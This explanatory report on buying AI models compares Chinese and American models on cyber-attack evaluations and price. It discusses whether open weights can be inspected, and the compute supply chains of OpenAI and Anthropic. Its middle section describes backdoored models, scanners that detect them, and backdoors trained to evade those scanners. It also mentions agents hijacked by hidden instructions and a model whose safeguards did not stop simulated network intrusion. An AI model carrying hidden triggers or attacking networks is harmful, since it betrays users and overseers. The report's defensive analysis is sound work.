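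The other test simulated a break-in to a company network of about 20 computers. It had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, so average progress is better evidence of the gap. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. The network had no defenders, and the evaluators had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

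These results matter to every agency, even those that would never buy the model, because a ban on government devices doesn't keep attackers from downloading it. The assessment covered neither hijacking nor slant, so it provides little evidence about whether Kimi K3 is safe to use. In release notes quoted by Woodward and Rogoyski, Moonshot warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous, and advises setting explicit limits.

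### Price

Whether Chinese models are cheaper than American ones, as their reputation suggests, depends on the year and the task. In the 2025 tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar results. By spring 2026 the advantage had mostly reversed. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, DeepSeek's model ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive.

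The list prices show why the range is so wide. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, and charge less for text the model has recently processed.

| Price per million tokens | New input | Repeated input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.74 | $0.0145 | $3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 |

A task with 100,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens costs about 21 cents on DeepSeek and 12 cents on GPT-5.4 mini if all the input is new. If 90 per cent of the input is repeated, it costs 5.4 cents on DeepSeek and 5.9 cents on GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek becomes cheaper once about 85 per cent of the input is repeated. Agents often exceed that share because they resend the whole history of a job at every step. An office that asks one-off questions about new documents would probably pay more for DeepSeek than for GPT-5.4 mini.

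These are also the prices DeepSeek charges for its own service, which the bans stop many officials from using. An agency that uses a hosted copy pays the host's price, and one that runs the weights itself pays for chips and staff. V4 Pro is also less capable than the best American models. CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind them, while the benchmarks DeepSeek chose suggested about two.

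### Why buyers choose them anyway

Many buyers don't need the best model. Airbnb runs its customer-service agent on a mix of models from several makers. Chief executive Brian Chesky said in an October 2025 interview that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called very good, fast and cheap. He said Airbnb used OpenAI's newest models less in its live service because faster and cheaper ones were available. Cheaper models suit customer service because the questions repeat, the company can measure how many the agent resolves, and customers are unlikely to ask anything that would draw a slanted answer about Taiwan.

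Singapore's choice had more to do with languages. AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, makes SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. It built earlier versions on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and in November 2025 it released one built on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Alibaba had trained the Qwen model on text in 119 languages and dialects and released it under a licence that lets anyone change and sell it. When compressed, the model can run on a good laptop. AI Singapore trained it further on regional text, which costs far less than training a model from scratch.

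The programme holds the model's weights, so it depends on Alibaba only for the next base model. That dependence is mild because AI Singapore has its own training text and its own tests of Southeast Asian languages, and it has changed base models before. The risk to watch is slanted answers, since many Singaporeans will use the model in Chinese, the language in which CAISI found other Chinese models most slanted.

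Besides being a hedge against lost access, open weights are useful for security work. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend them off. Defenders who run the weights themselves don't have to get past a provider's cyber filters.

### Whether anyone can inspect the weights

Nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its billions of weights, the way a programmer can by reading the code of open-source software. This weakens the common argument that open weights are safer because anyone can inspect them. Open weights do let outsiders test the exact model they will run, as often as they like and without the developer watching. CrowdStrike could show that R1's refusals came from the weights rather than from a filter only because it had the weights.

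Inspecting a model's internals can sometimes reveal a political slant. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared the internals of different models and found a feature in R1 and in Qwen3 that corresponds to agreement with the Chinese government. It helped that the researchers had a good idea of what to look for. They then turned the feature up and down and scored how the answers to 30 neutral questions on sensitive subjects changed.

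A backdoor is much harder to find because it stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input, and the buyer knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour it sets off. In February 2026 Microsoft released a scanner that relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor. The scanner gets the model to output these examples, then checks whether any phrase dominates the model's attention and makes its output unusually predictable. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 planted backdoors in tests, with no false alarms.

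Microsoft got this good result on small models of up to 14 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, 200 times as many. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and Microsoft says that triggers for varied output, such as insecure code, are harder to reconstruct. Leaked examples may also be rare. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) drew 512 unprompted samples from a model with a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about fictional worlds such as Harry Potter, and only one sample had anything to do with the backdoor.

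Khilar's own method compares the suspect model's weights with those of a trusted original, without running the model, and finds words to which the changes respond unusually strongly. It identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. But when Khilar trained backdoors to avoid this test, the method failed every time, and the backdoors worked as well as before. The method also needs a clean original. A buyer who suspects that a third party modified Qwen can use Alibaba's release, but a buyer who suspects Alibaba itself has no clean original to compare against.

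Cryptographers have proved that, in certain kinds of neural network, someone who sets the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection will find. Khilar also cites an argument that a backdoor planted through training data must be learnable, and that an inspector with the weights can therefore reconstruct it. A model's developer could use either method, so inspecting the weights may not reveal a backdoor.

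The US intelligence agencies' research arm spent several years studying how to detect sabotaged models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* that examining a model's weights works much better on small models than on large ones. Running the model to search for the trigger worked better but takes a lot of computing. They also found that models can pick up exploitable quirks by accident, which makes sabotage hard to tell from sloppy training. The flawed code that R1 writes when prompts mention Tibet may be an example of such a quirk.

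None of these checks is possible on a closed model that a buyer reaches only over a network, so open weights give a buyer more evidence, though much less than the word "inspect" implies. For now, an agency learns more by running the model on its own work, in the languages its staff use and with the names that appear in its files. It can also disconnect the model from the internet, which stops a hidden behaviour from sending documents out but not from corrupting an answer. Reese and colleagues warn that nobody can yet be sure of removing a backdoor completely, so an agency that finds one should switch to another model, which is fairly easy when the weights were free and the agency has kept its tests.

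## OpenAI: from one cloud supplier to several

An agency that runs open weights can change models fairly easily, but a lab finds it much harder to change the machines on which it trains and runs its models, because few companies have enough chips. OpenAI relied on Microsoft alone until early 2025. By April 2026 it had large contracts with several cloud providers and could sell its models through any of them. These contracts made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft, but several of its suppliers now need it to grow fast enough to pay them.

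### Microsoft's exclusive rights

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its "exclusive cloud provider". OpenAI (2019) explained that it needed a lot of capital for computing power. Building a product could have earned the money but would have changed its focus, so it decided to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling it. By April 2026 Microsoft had invested $13 billion, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026).

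Microsoft came to hold exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's computing power and to host its application programming interface (API) on the Azure cloud. Other companies' software uses OpenAI's models through this API. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply computing power before its right to host the API.

| Date | What OpenAI could buy | What OpenAI could sell |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Cloud computing from Microsoft only | Licences, with Microsoft as preferred partner |
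| January 2025 | New capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declined to supply it | API on Azure only |
| October 2025 | Computing from anyone | API on any cloud for US national-security customers, on Azure for everyone else |
| April 2026 | Computing from anyone | All products on any cloud, but on Azure first |

Microsoft (2025) announced the first change in January 2025. It kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it any new work before going to a competitor, but it let OpenAI build extra capacity, mainly for research and training. OpenAI signed a deal with Google that summer, and in September it agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years.

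Microsoft's right of first refusal ended on 28 October 2025 in exchange for OpenAI's commitment to buy another $250 billion of Azure services (OpenAI, 2025). This left OpenAI free to buy compute from any supplier. Six days later, OpenAI (2025) announced a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon. Amazon could supply Nvidia chips immediately, and the companies aimed to have all the capacity running by the end of 2026.

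In February 2026, OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its Amazon contract (OpenAI, 2026). The deal came close to the limits of Microsoft's remaining rights, because Azure was still the only cloud for OpenAI's ordinary API, in which a program sends a prompt, gets an answer and closes the connection. OpenAI and Amazon planned a "stateful" service, which remembers earlier work and can reach a customer's tools and data. Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that their agreements had always allowed for such collaborations. Microsoft never sued, but Foley writes that it "made some noises about disputing" the deal.

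On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amendment to its agreement with Microsoft. OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud provider, and Microsoft's licence to its technology is no longer exclusive.

The amendment also replaced a vague end date with fixed ones. Under the October terms, Microsoft's exclusive rights would have lasted until OpenAI declared that it had built artificial general intelligence (roughly, an AI that matches people at most tasks) and an independent panel agreed. The companies could have argued for years about whether that had happened. Now the licence runs until 2032, and OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap.

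### What each company wanted

OpenAI mainly wanted capacity, but it also wanted customers who already kept their data on another cloud. Amazon had 28 per cent of the world cloud market in 2025, according to figures in Washington Technology's *OpenAI announces availability across cloud providers*. A bank with its records and access controls on Amazon's cloud can use OpenAI's models there without setting up a second cloud. Security got little attention in the November announcement, which listed it with price, performance and scale as an advantage of Amazon's cloud.

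Amazon wanted a big customer for Trainium, the AI chip it designs as a cheaper alternative to Nvidia's. OpenAI agreed to use two gigawatts of Trainium capacity, and Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. According to Amazon's filings, reported by GeekWire, Amazon must invest $35 billion of this if OpenAI reaches a redacted milestone or files to go public. That obligation expires at the end of 2028, or earlier if the two companies' collaboration agreement ends. If OpenAI fell out with Amazon, it could therefore lose both a sales channel and $35 billion of investment.

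Microsoft wanted a return on its investment in OpenAI. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology* reported that Microsoft's shares fell about 3 per cent on the day of the April amendment because companies had lost a reason to choose Azure. But Microsoft still owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI, and in February its share of OpenAI's revenue included sales through other clouds, so it earned something even when a customer bought from Amazon. It also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own sales of the models. David Berry, an analyst whom Foley quotes, thinks Microsoft was also reducing its exposure to OpenAI. Microsoft had invested $5 billion in Anthropic the year before.

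### How much OpenAI has promised

By December 2026 OpenAI had promised five suppliers about $730 billion. Besides the big cloud companies, the suppliers include CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, and Cerebras, which designs its own chips.

| Supplier | OpenAI's commitment | Compared with the supplier's order book | Share price on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion | 45% | −9.4% |
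| Microsoft | $250 billion | 37% | −3.7% |
| Amazon | $138 billion | 24% (cloud division) | −1.7% |
| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion | 17% | −12.2% |
| Cerebras | More than $20 billion | Not given | −17.7% |

The Microsoft and Amazon sums match OpenAI's own announcements. The rest of the table comes from *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026), an analysis on a German stock-market site that draws on company statements, Reuters and the *Wall Street Journal*. According to the analysis, many of the sums are ceilings rather than guaranteed sales. CoreWeave's sum is clearly a ceiling, since its three contracts are worth "up to" that amount.

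The suppliers' shares of the total are about 41, 34, 19, 3 and 3 per cent. The effective number of suppliers, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares (0.324), is about 3.1, compared with one until early 2025.

The effective number measures how evenly OpenAI has spread its orders, not whether suppliers will fill them. If Oracle delivered only half of what it has promised, the number would rise slightly, to 3.2, even though OpenAI would have lost a fifth of its orders by value.

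The calculation also leaves out Google's cloud, OpenAI's site in the Gulf and any contract with an undisclosed price. One such contract is with TensorWave, a small cloud provider that will supply 457 megawatts of computing on AMD chips over six years (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity*). OpenAI also has agreements with the chip companies Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD for another 26 gigawatts, but only the AMD agreement is firm. Adding these agreements to the table would count some computing twice, because the AMD chips that TensorWave installs are part of the AMD agreement.

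OpenAI has committed to spend more than 14 times its yearly revenue, which was running at about $50 billion at the end of November. The contracts last several years, so comparing them with one year's revenue overstates the gap. Even spread over eight years, the longest contract term, the commitments would average about $91 billion a year. Oracle's contract alone comes to about $60 billion a year from 2027. OpenAI has to grow quickly, keep raising money or buy less than it promised.

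According to Schick's *Alarm bei OpenAI*, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2026 that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, had warned colleagues that the company might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue didn't grow fast enough. Friar and Sam Altman, the chief executive, said reports of a disagreement or a retreat from spending were ridiculous.

### Suppliers that depend on OpenAI

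Oracle depends on OpenAI more than the other large suppliers do. Oracle (2026) reported in September that its customers had ordered $664 billion of services it had yet to deliver. Oracle doesn't publish OpenAI's share of that, but one estimate is about 45 per cent and the bank JPMorgan's is almost half. Microsoft disclosed early in 2026 that OpenAI accounted for 45 per cent of its $625 billion in cloud orders.

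The same percentage is a much bigger risk for Oracle. Microsoft has a large and very profitable business besides OpenAI, while Oracle is building data centres largely with borrowed money. From June to August 2026, Oracle spent $5 billion more than it took in. Its credit rating is one step above junk, and the yield on its bonds due in 2036 reached a record 8.91 per cent, according to *Oracle-Aktie* (2026).

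On 20 November Oracle announced that it had all the money it needed for the OpenAI contract, after raising about $10 billion in shares and $10 billion in debt, as CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise* reported. Infobae's *Oracle asegura que tiene fondos para cumplir su contrato* (2026) explains that the plan also relies on vendor credit, customers' own equipment and advance payments. Suppliers and customers are therefore carrying part of the cost of Oracle's expansion. Oracle's shares rose 14 per cent on the next trading day, but this is weak evidence that the plan convinced investors, since Nvidia rose 34 per cent the same day for unrelated reasons.

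Two weeks later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's revenue had stalled since September and was about 20 per cent below its internal target. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that its revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. Investors sold AI stocks anyway, and Oracle's shares fell more than 9 per cent on 4 December.

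OpenAI explains only part of these falls. A weak American jobs report came out the same day, and the Nasdaq index fell 2.4 per cent. Still, Oracle fell about four times as far as the index. CoreWeave fell further than Oracle, although OpenAI makes up a smaller part of its orders, so debt seems to matter as well. NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?* points out that companies like CoreWeave, unlike chip designers, have to finance data centres and maintain capacity.

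Oracle could rent the machines to someone else if OpenAI bought less. In September, Oracle still had more demand for AI computing than it could supply. But if OpenAI can't pay because customers are spending less on AI, other labs will probably want fewer chips too.

Amazon and Nvidia invest in OpenAI as well as selling it computing. OpenAI has lent Cerebras $1 billion and holds warrants to buy Cerebras shares. The ties help OpenAI and these suppliers build faster while revenue grows. When growth slows, OpenAI finds it harder to raise money just as investors become more nervous about its suppliers. Having 3.1 effective suppliers offers limited protection, because a slowdown at OpenAI would weaken several of them at once.

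### If a supplier ran out of money

If the owner of a data center that OpenAI uses went bankrupt, the effect on OpenAI would depend on whether the machines were already running. A working site, such as Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model, would probably keep operating. American bankruptcy law usually lets a company stay in business while a court holds off its creditors, and the creditors would want OpenAI's payments to continue.

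The danger would come later, when the bankrupt company could ask the court to let it drop a money-losing contract, or could sell the site. OpenAI might then have to pay more, move out, or accept an owner it had not chosen, whose staff would run the machines holding OpenAI's model weights and customer data.

If lenders stopped financing an unfinished site, OpenAI could keep running its existing models, but it would have to delay training the next one or find the chips elsewhere. Replacing the 4.5 gigawatts that Oracle plans to build for OpenAI beyond the first Abilene site would take about ten contracts the size of TensorWave's. TensorWave signed in November 2026, expects its first capacity in the first half of 2027 and should finish by early 2028. Larger cloud companies might move faster, but OpenAI would be competing with other labs for their chips.

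Government customers might not notice at first, since their service depends on the machines that run today's models. They would notice if OpenAI had to move computing power from its customers to training.

### Reaching agencies through an approved cloud

The looser terms let OpenAI offer its API to US national-security customers on any cloud from October 2025, six months before it could do so for everyone. Intelligence and defence agencies already used Amazon's classified cloud, so OpenAI could now offer them the API there.

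Civilian agencies got a similar choice in April 2026. On the day of the amendment, OpenAI announced that it had obtained FedRAMP Moderate authorisation through the programme's newer 20x track. The next day, Amazon said that OpenAI's models and coding agent, Codex, were coming to Bedrock, its service offering models from many companies. Washington Technology described OpenAI as a possible replacement for Claude after the government's order to stop using it.

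An agency can start using OpenAI's models sooner through an approved cloud it already uses, because it has a contract, has authorised the cloud for its data, and has set up user accounts and logs. FedRAMP lets the cloud provider add the models to an approved AI service with only a notice to customers, whereas a supplier without approval would need its own certification.

FedRAMP's approval covers how the host protects an agency's data, but it leaves the model itself largely untested. It doesn't require anyone to measure how often the model's answers are wrong, or to check whether it refuses lawful work, whether an attacker could hijack it with an instruction hidden in an email, or whether its training left a hidden behaviour. The agency has to run those tests itself, and it should repeat them if it moves from Azure to Amazon, because each host can apply its own filters and settings. The copies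 of DeepSeek's R1 showed how much answers can differ between hosts.

A service that keeps its work in memory needs still more testing. An ordinary model that follows a hidden instruction gives one bad answer, but a stateful agent might store the instruction and follow it again in later tasks. Adding such a service seems to be one of the changes that FedRAMP requires providers to announce in advance, which at least gives an agency time to test it.

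The June order showed that buying a model through a second cloud doesn't help if the model is withdrawn. An agency also has to check where a product runs, because the company that sells it may not host it. Amazon became the only outside cloud provider to sell Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents, but in February 2026 Frontier still ran on Azure. An agency that bought it from Amazon to rely less on Microsoft would still have lost access whenever Azure went down.

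## Anthropic: several kinds of chip, and suppliers that are also rivals

OpenAI reduced its dependence on Microsoft by signing up more cloud companies. Anthropic also spread its work over several kinds of chip. More is public about Anthropic's contracts than about OpenAI's because Anthropic published a share prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 and 10 November, before listing on the Nasdaq on 19 November.

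### One model on four kinds of chip

Anthropic runs Claude on graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD, Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. It has built a "proprietary orchestration layer", software that decides which jobs run on which chips at which cloud provider. Anthropic's prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), says this took "years of significant investment".

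The work is slow because a model doesn't run on every chip as written. Programmers write it as a series of mathematical operations, and a program called a compiler turns these into instructions for one kind of chip. Chips differ in how much memory they have, how they pass data to their neighbours and how precisely they store numbers. Engineers therefore have to tune and test the most demanding operations separately for each kind of chip, and redo much of that work for a new model.

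Nvidia's chips are the easiest to program, because the company has been improving its software, Cuda, since 2006. The alternatives are less mature, and an early customer for a new chip does some of the chipmaker's testing. According to Semafor's *The tiny chips behind Amazon's big AI investment*, Amazon's chip designers once lent Anthropic a first-generation Trainium to try over a weekend, and an Anthropic employee found a flaw in its compiler before the weekend ended.

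In return, Anthropic can move work around. In October 2025 Claude was running on a million of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, spread over Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. Most of them handled customers' requests. In the evenings Anthropic used some for training, then paused it by day when customers returned (Albergotti, 2025, *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*).

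Anthropic could do something similar if a supplier failed. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that serving customers took at most 27 per cent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026, so Anthropic could interrupt a lot of research before cutting service to customers. But the software can't create spare chips. When demand outran supply in the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing at much higher prices and made an operating loss of $567 million. It also told investors that moving its work to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming" and might make its use of chips less efficient.

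### How many suppliers Anthropic has

Five suppliers account for most of what Anthropic has promised to spend. Tom's Hardware collected the terms from the October prospectus.

| Supplier | Amount | What the figure measures | Chips | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Rent for equipment, without interest | Google's TPUs | Only after a default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | A ceiling | Nvidia | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
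| Google | At least $114.5 billion | A minimum, owed even if unused | Google's TPUs | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | A minimum, owed even if unused | Trainium and others | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | A minimum, owed even if unused | Nvidia | Only after a serious breach by Microsoft, or for capacity it fails to deliver |

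The shares are about 29, 22, 21, 20 and 8 per cent, so the effective number of suppliers is 4.5, compared with 3.1 for OpenAI. This figure is rough because it adds minimums, a ceiling and rents as if they were equivalent. The November amendment raised Google's minimum to about $121 billion, but that hardly changes the result.

SpaceXAI, the part of Elon Musk's SpaceX that makes Grok, will charge Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could then leave if demand falls, but SpaceXAI, a competitor, could also take the chips back. Without SpaceXAI, the effective number is 3.5.

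Even 3.5 suppliers would overstate the diversity, because the Google and Broadcom contracts, which make up half of the total, are both for TPUs. Google designs the chips and Broadcom helps turn the designs into working hardware. If Amazon's contract counts entirely as Trainium, which is a simplification, then TPUs have 50 per cent, Nvidia 30 per cent and Trainium 20 per cent, for an effective number of 2.6 kinds of chip. The number is still 2.6 after including the other deals in the prospectus, which are with the cloud companies Nscale and Lambda, with AMD, and for another $125–150 billion of TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031.

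TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the advanced chips for all of these designs, so the effective number of suppliers at the manufacturing stage is close to one. Anthropic calls its dependence on Taiwanese manufacturing a significant vulnerability and lists natural disasters, tension with China, power cuts and trade restrictions as possible causes of disruption, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. TSMC has already been unable to meet demand at times. If it stopped production, installed chips would keep running and Anthropic could keep serving its customers for a while, but its next models would be late, as would those of nearly every competitor.

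Using several kinds of chip still protects Anthropic from a flaw in one design, a shortage of one type, or a steep price rise by one seller.

Outsiders also can't be sure they know all the suppliers. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the prospectus with the filings of Anthropic's partners and counted 18 relationships, only four of which both sides named. The prospectus never mentions the cloud company Akamai, to which Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion.

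### Whether Anthropic can pay

Anthropic's firm commitments total $895.4 billion, about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. OpenAI's ratio is similar. Anthropic's near-term position is better, since only $69.8 billion falls due within a year and it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Its listing then raised $107.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

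Anthropic depends heavily on customers who have promised very little. They mostly pay for what they use, and many can stop with little or no notice. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that in June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of signed sales it had yet to deliver.

Broadcom has agreed to let Anthropic pay up to $42 billion of its rent with notes, a form of debt, which would help if Anthropic ran short of cash. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that the interest is 9 per cent a year, added to the debt rather than paid. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 per cent and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 85 per cent of the market price. Missing those conditions would therefore give Anthropic's largest supplier a bigger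 claim on the company.

### Suppliers that invest, resell and compete

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to Anthropic, own part of it, sell Claude to their own customers and offer competing AI models. The prospectus describes them as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. In an earlier confidential draft, Anthropic warned more bluntly that relying on a few partners "could give rise to conflicts of interest" and reduce its access to compute, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

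Customers of the three cloud companies accounted for 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. The cloud provider bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Reuters calculated that the fee averaged about 16 cents per dollar in 2025, but it may have risen a lot since. Fees to sales partners grew by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. If all of that had gone to the three cloud companies, they would have kept about 35 cents of every dollar, but some went to other partners, so the true figure is lower.

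Anthropic warned investors that rival suppliers could harm it by giving their own models priority for scarce chips, promoting those models over Claude on their platforms, or using what they learn from its contracts. The cloud companies can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, and they know how much computing it needs and when. A competitor could learn a good deal about its plans from this information.

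Amazon and Google would each lose a lot of money by withholding chips from Anthropic, because their stakes were each worth more than $100 billion at the price of the share offering. They also have little formal control over the company. Amazon's shares carry no votes and it has no seat on the board, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Amazon's stake is limited to 12 per cent and Google's to 14.99 per cent, although each company can waive its own limit.

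June's export order is the closest thing to a test of whether a supplier would use its position against a rival, since it followed a report by Amazon's researchers on a jailbreak in Fable 5. But Amazon resells Claude and lost access to the model too, so the episode is weak evidence that it did. It does show that a large partner tests the product closely and that its findings can reach the government.

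Ordinary scarcity is a larger risk than sabotage, but the two are easy to confuse. Google has a limited number of TPUs and needs them for its own Gemini models. If a delivery is late, Anthropic may never find out whether Google had a shortage or chose to serve itself first. The published contracts don't help outsiders judge this, because the companies redacted the prices and the amounts of capacity that trigger some of the funding.

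More of the company's suppliers became shareholders when it listed. AMD, Broadcom, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the public one.

### Leasing data centres directly

To depend less on its rivals, Anthropic has a programme called Anthropic Direct. Partners find the land and electricity, then construct and run the buildings, and Anthropic leases the capacity. An early version was a $50 billion plan with the British company Fluidstack for sites in Texas, New York and elsewhere, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025). By June 2026 Anthropic had preliminary agreements for more than a dozen American sites with a combined capacity of over a gigawatt.

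The programme relies on outside money. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, while it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Some of its power contracts run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases, so it has committed to paying for electricity long after it replaces its current machines.

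Suppliers have had to guarantee some of this. In a $63 billion deal announced on the day of the prospectus, banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom's equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover the gap between the equipment's resale price and 72.5 per cent of the debt, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. For example, if $10 billion is outstanding and the chips sell for $4 billion, Broadcom pays $3.25 billion and the lenders lose the remaining $2.75 billion. A resale price that low is quite possible, because few companies have software that runs on TPUs.

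Anthropic Direct takes a competing cloud company out of the arrangement, which should hide more of Anthropic's plans from its rivals. Anthropic will still depend almost as much on Google's designs and on TSMC. The arrangement also adds landlords and operators whose staff will have physical access to the machines.

### Three faults in one summer

Running a model on several platforms makes it harder to know that customers get the same model everywhere. In August and early September 2025, when Anthropic was serving Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia chips, users complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) traced the complaints to three overlapping faults.

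| Fault | Where | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Mostly Anthropic's own service | 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August, and 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August |
| Wrong characters in answers | TPUs in Anthropic's own service | Opus 4 and 4.1 on 25–28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September; no share published |
| The likeliest next word left out | TPUs in Anthropic's own service | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3; no share published |

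The misrouting began when some ordinary requests went by mistake to servers that Anthropic was preparing for very long prompts. On 29 August, a routine change to how it balanced the load made this much worse. Routing was also "sticky", so if one request went to the wrong server, the user's next one was likely to go there too. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted.

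The wrong characters came from a faulty setting on the TPU servers. It sometimes gave a high probability to words that rarely belong in the context, so the answer to an English question might contain Thai or Chinese characters, or code might contain obvious errors.

The missing words had a more obscure cause. A model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and picking from the most likely ones. To save time, the TPU servers used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens. Some steps of the calculation stored numbers in 16 bits and others in 32, so different steps could rank different tokens first. Anthropic had worked around this in December 2024. In August 2025 it fixed what it thought was the underlying problem and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper flaw in the compiler. That flaw made the approximate method return completely wrong results for some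 combinations of model and workload, and it came and went depending on which operations ran nearby and whether engineers had switched on debugging tools. Anthropic moved to the exact method and accepted a small loss of speed.

Only the last two faults came from using a particular chip. But using several platforms made all three harder to find, because each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms, at different rates. Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company's privacy rules also stopped engineers from simply reading the conversations that had gone wrong.

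The service customers got depended heavily on the host. On Amazon's platform, misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, while on Google's it stayed below 0.0004 per cent. The TPU faults affected neither platform. An agency that tested Sonnet 4 on Amazon's cloud in August would have had an accurate picture of that service but a misleading one of Anthropic's own.

Small samples wouldn't have caught this. At a rate of 0.8 per cent, a tester needs about 370 requests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one misrouted request, and at 0.18 per cent about 1,660. The tester would then have to recognise that a fault had caused a slightly worse answer. With a few hundred test cases, a respectable number for an agency, testers can show that a model is suitable but not that every copy of it works correctly.

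A supplier that secretly swapped in a cheaper model, or an intruder who altered one host's copy, would also cause occasional odd answers on one platform. A checker can send the same prompt to two copies and compare the probabilities they give to each next token. Different chips round numbers differently, so the probabilities never match exactly. The checker has to allow some difference, and tampering within that margin looks like rounding. Anthropic responded to the faults by continuously running more sensitive tests on the systems that serve customers. That is the right place for them, but customers still have to trust the results.

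### Protecting weights in other companies' buildings

Any site that runs Claude needs a copy of its weights. Adding sites makes the service more reliable, since customers lose it only if all the sites fail, but it also makes theft more likely, since a thief needs the copy from only one. If each of six hosts had an independent 1 per cent chance a year of having the weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 5.9 per cent.

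The usual scale for this protection comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report by RAND, an American research institute. The report describes 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels according to which attackers each should stop.

| Level | Should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
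| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
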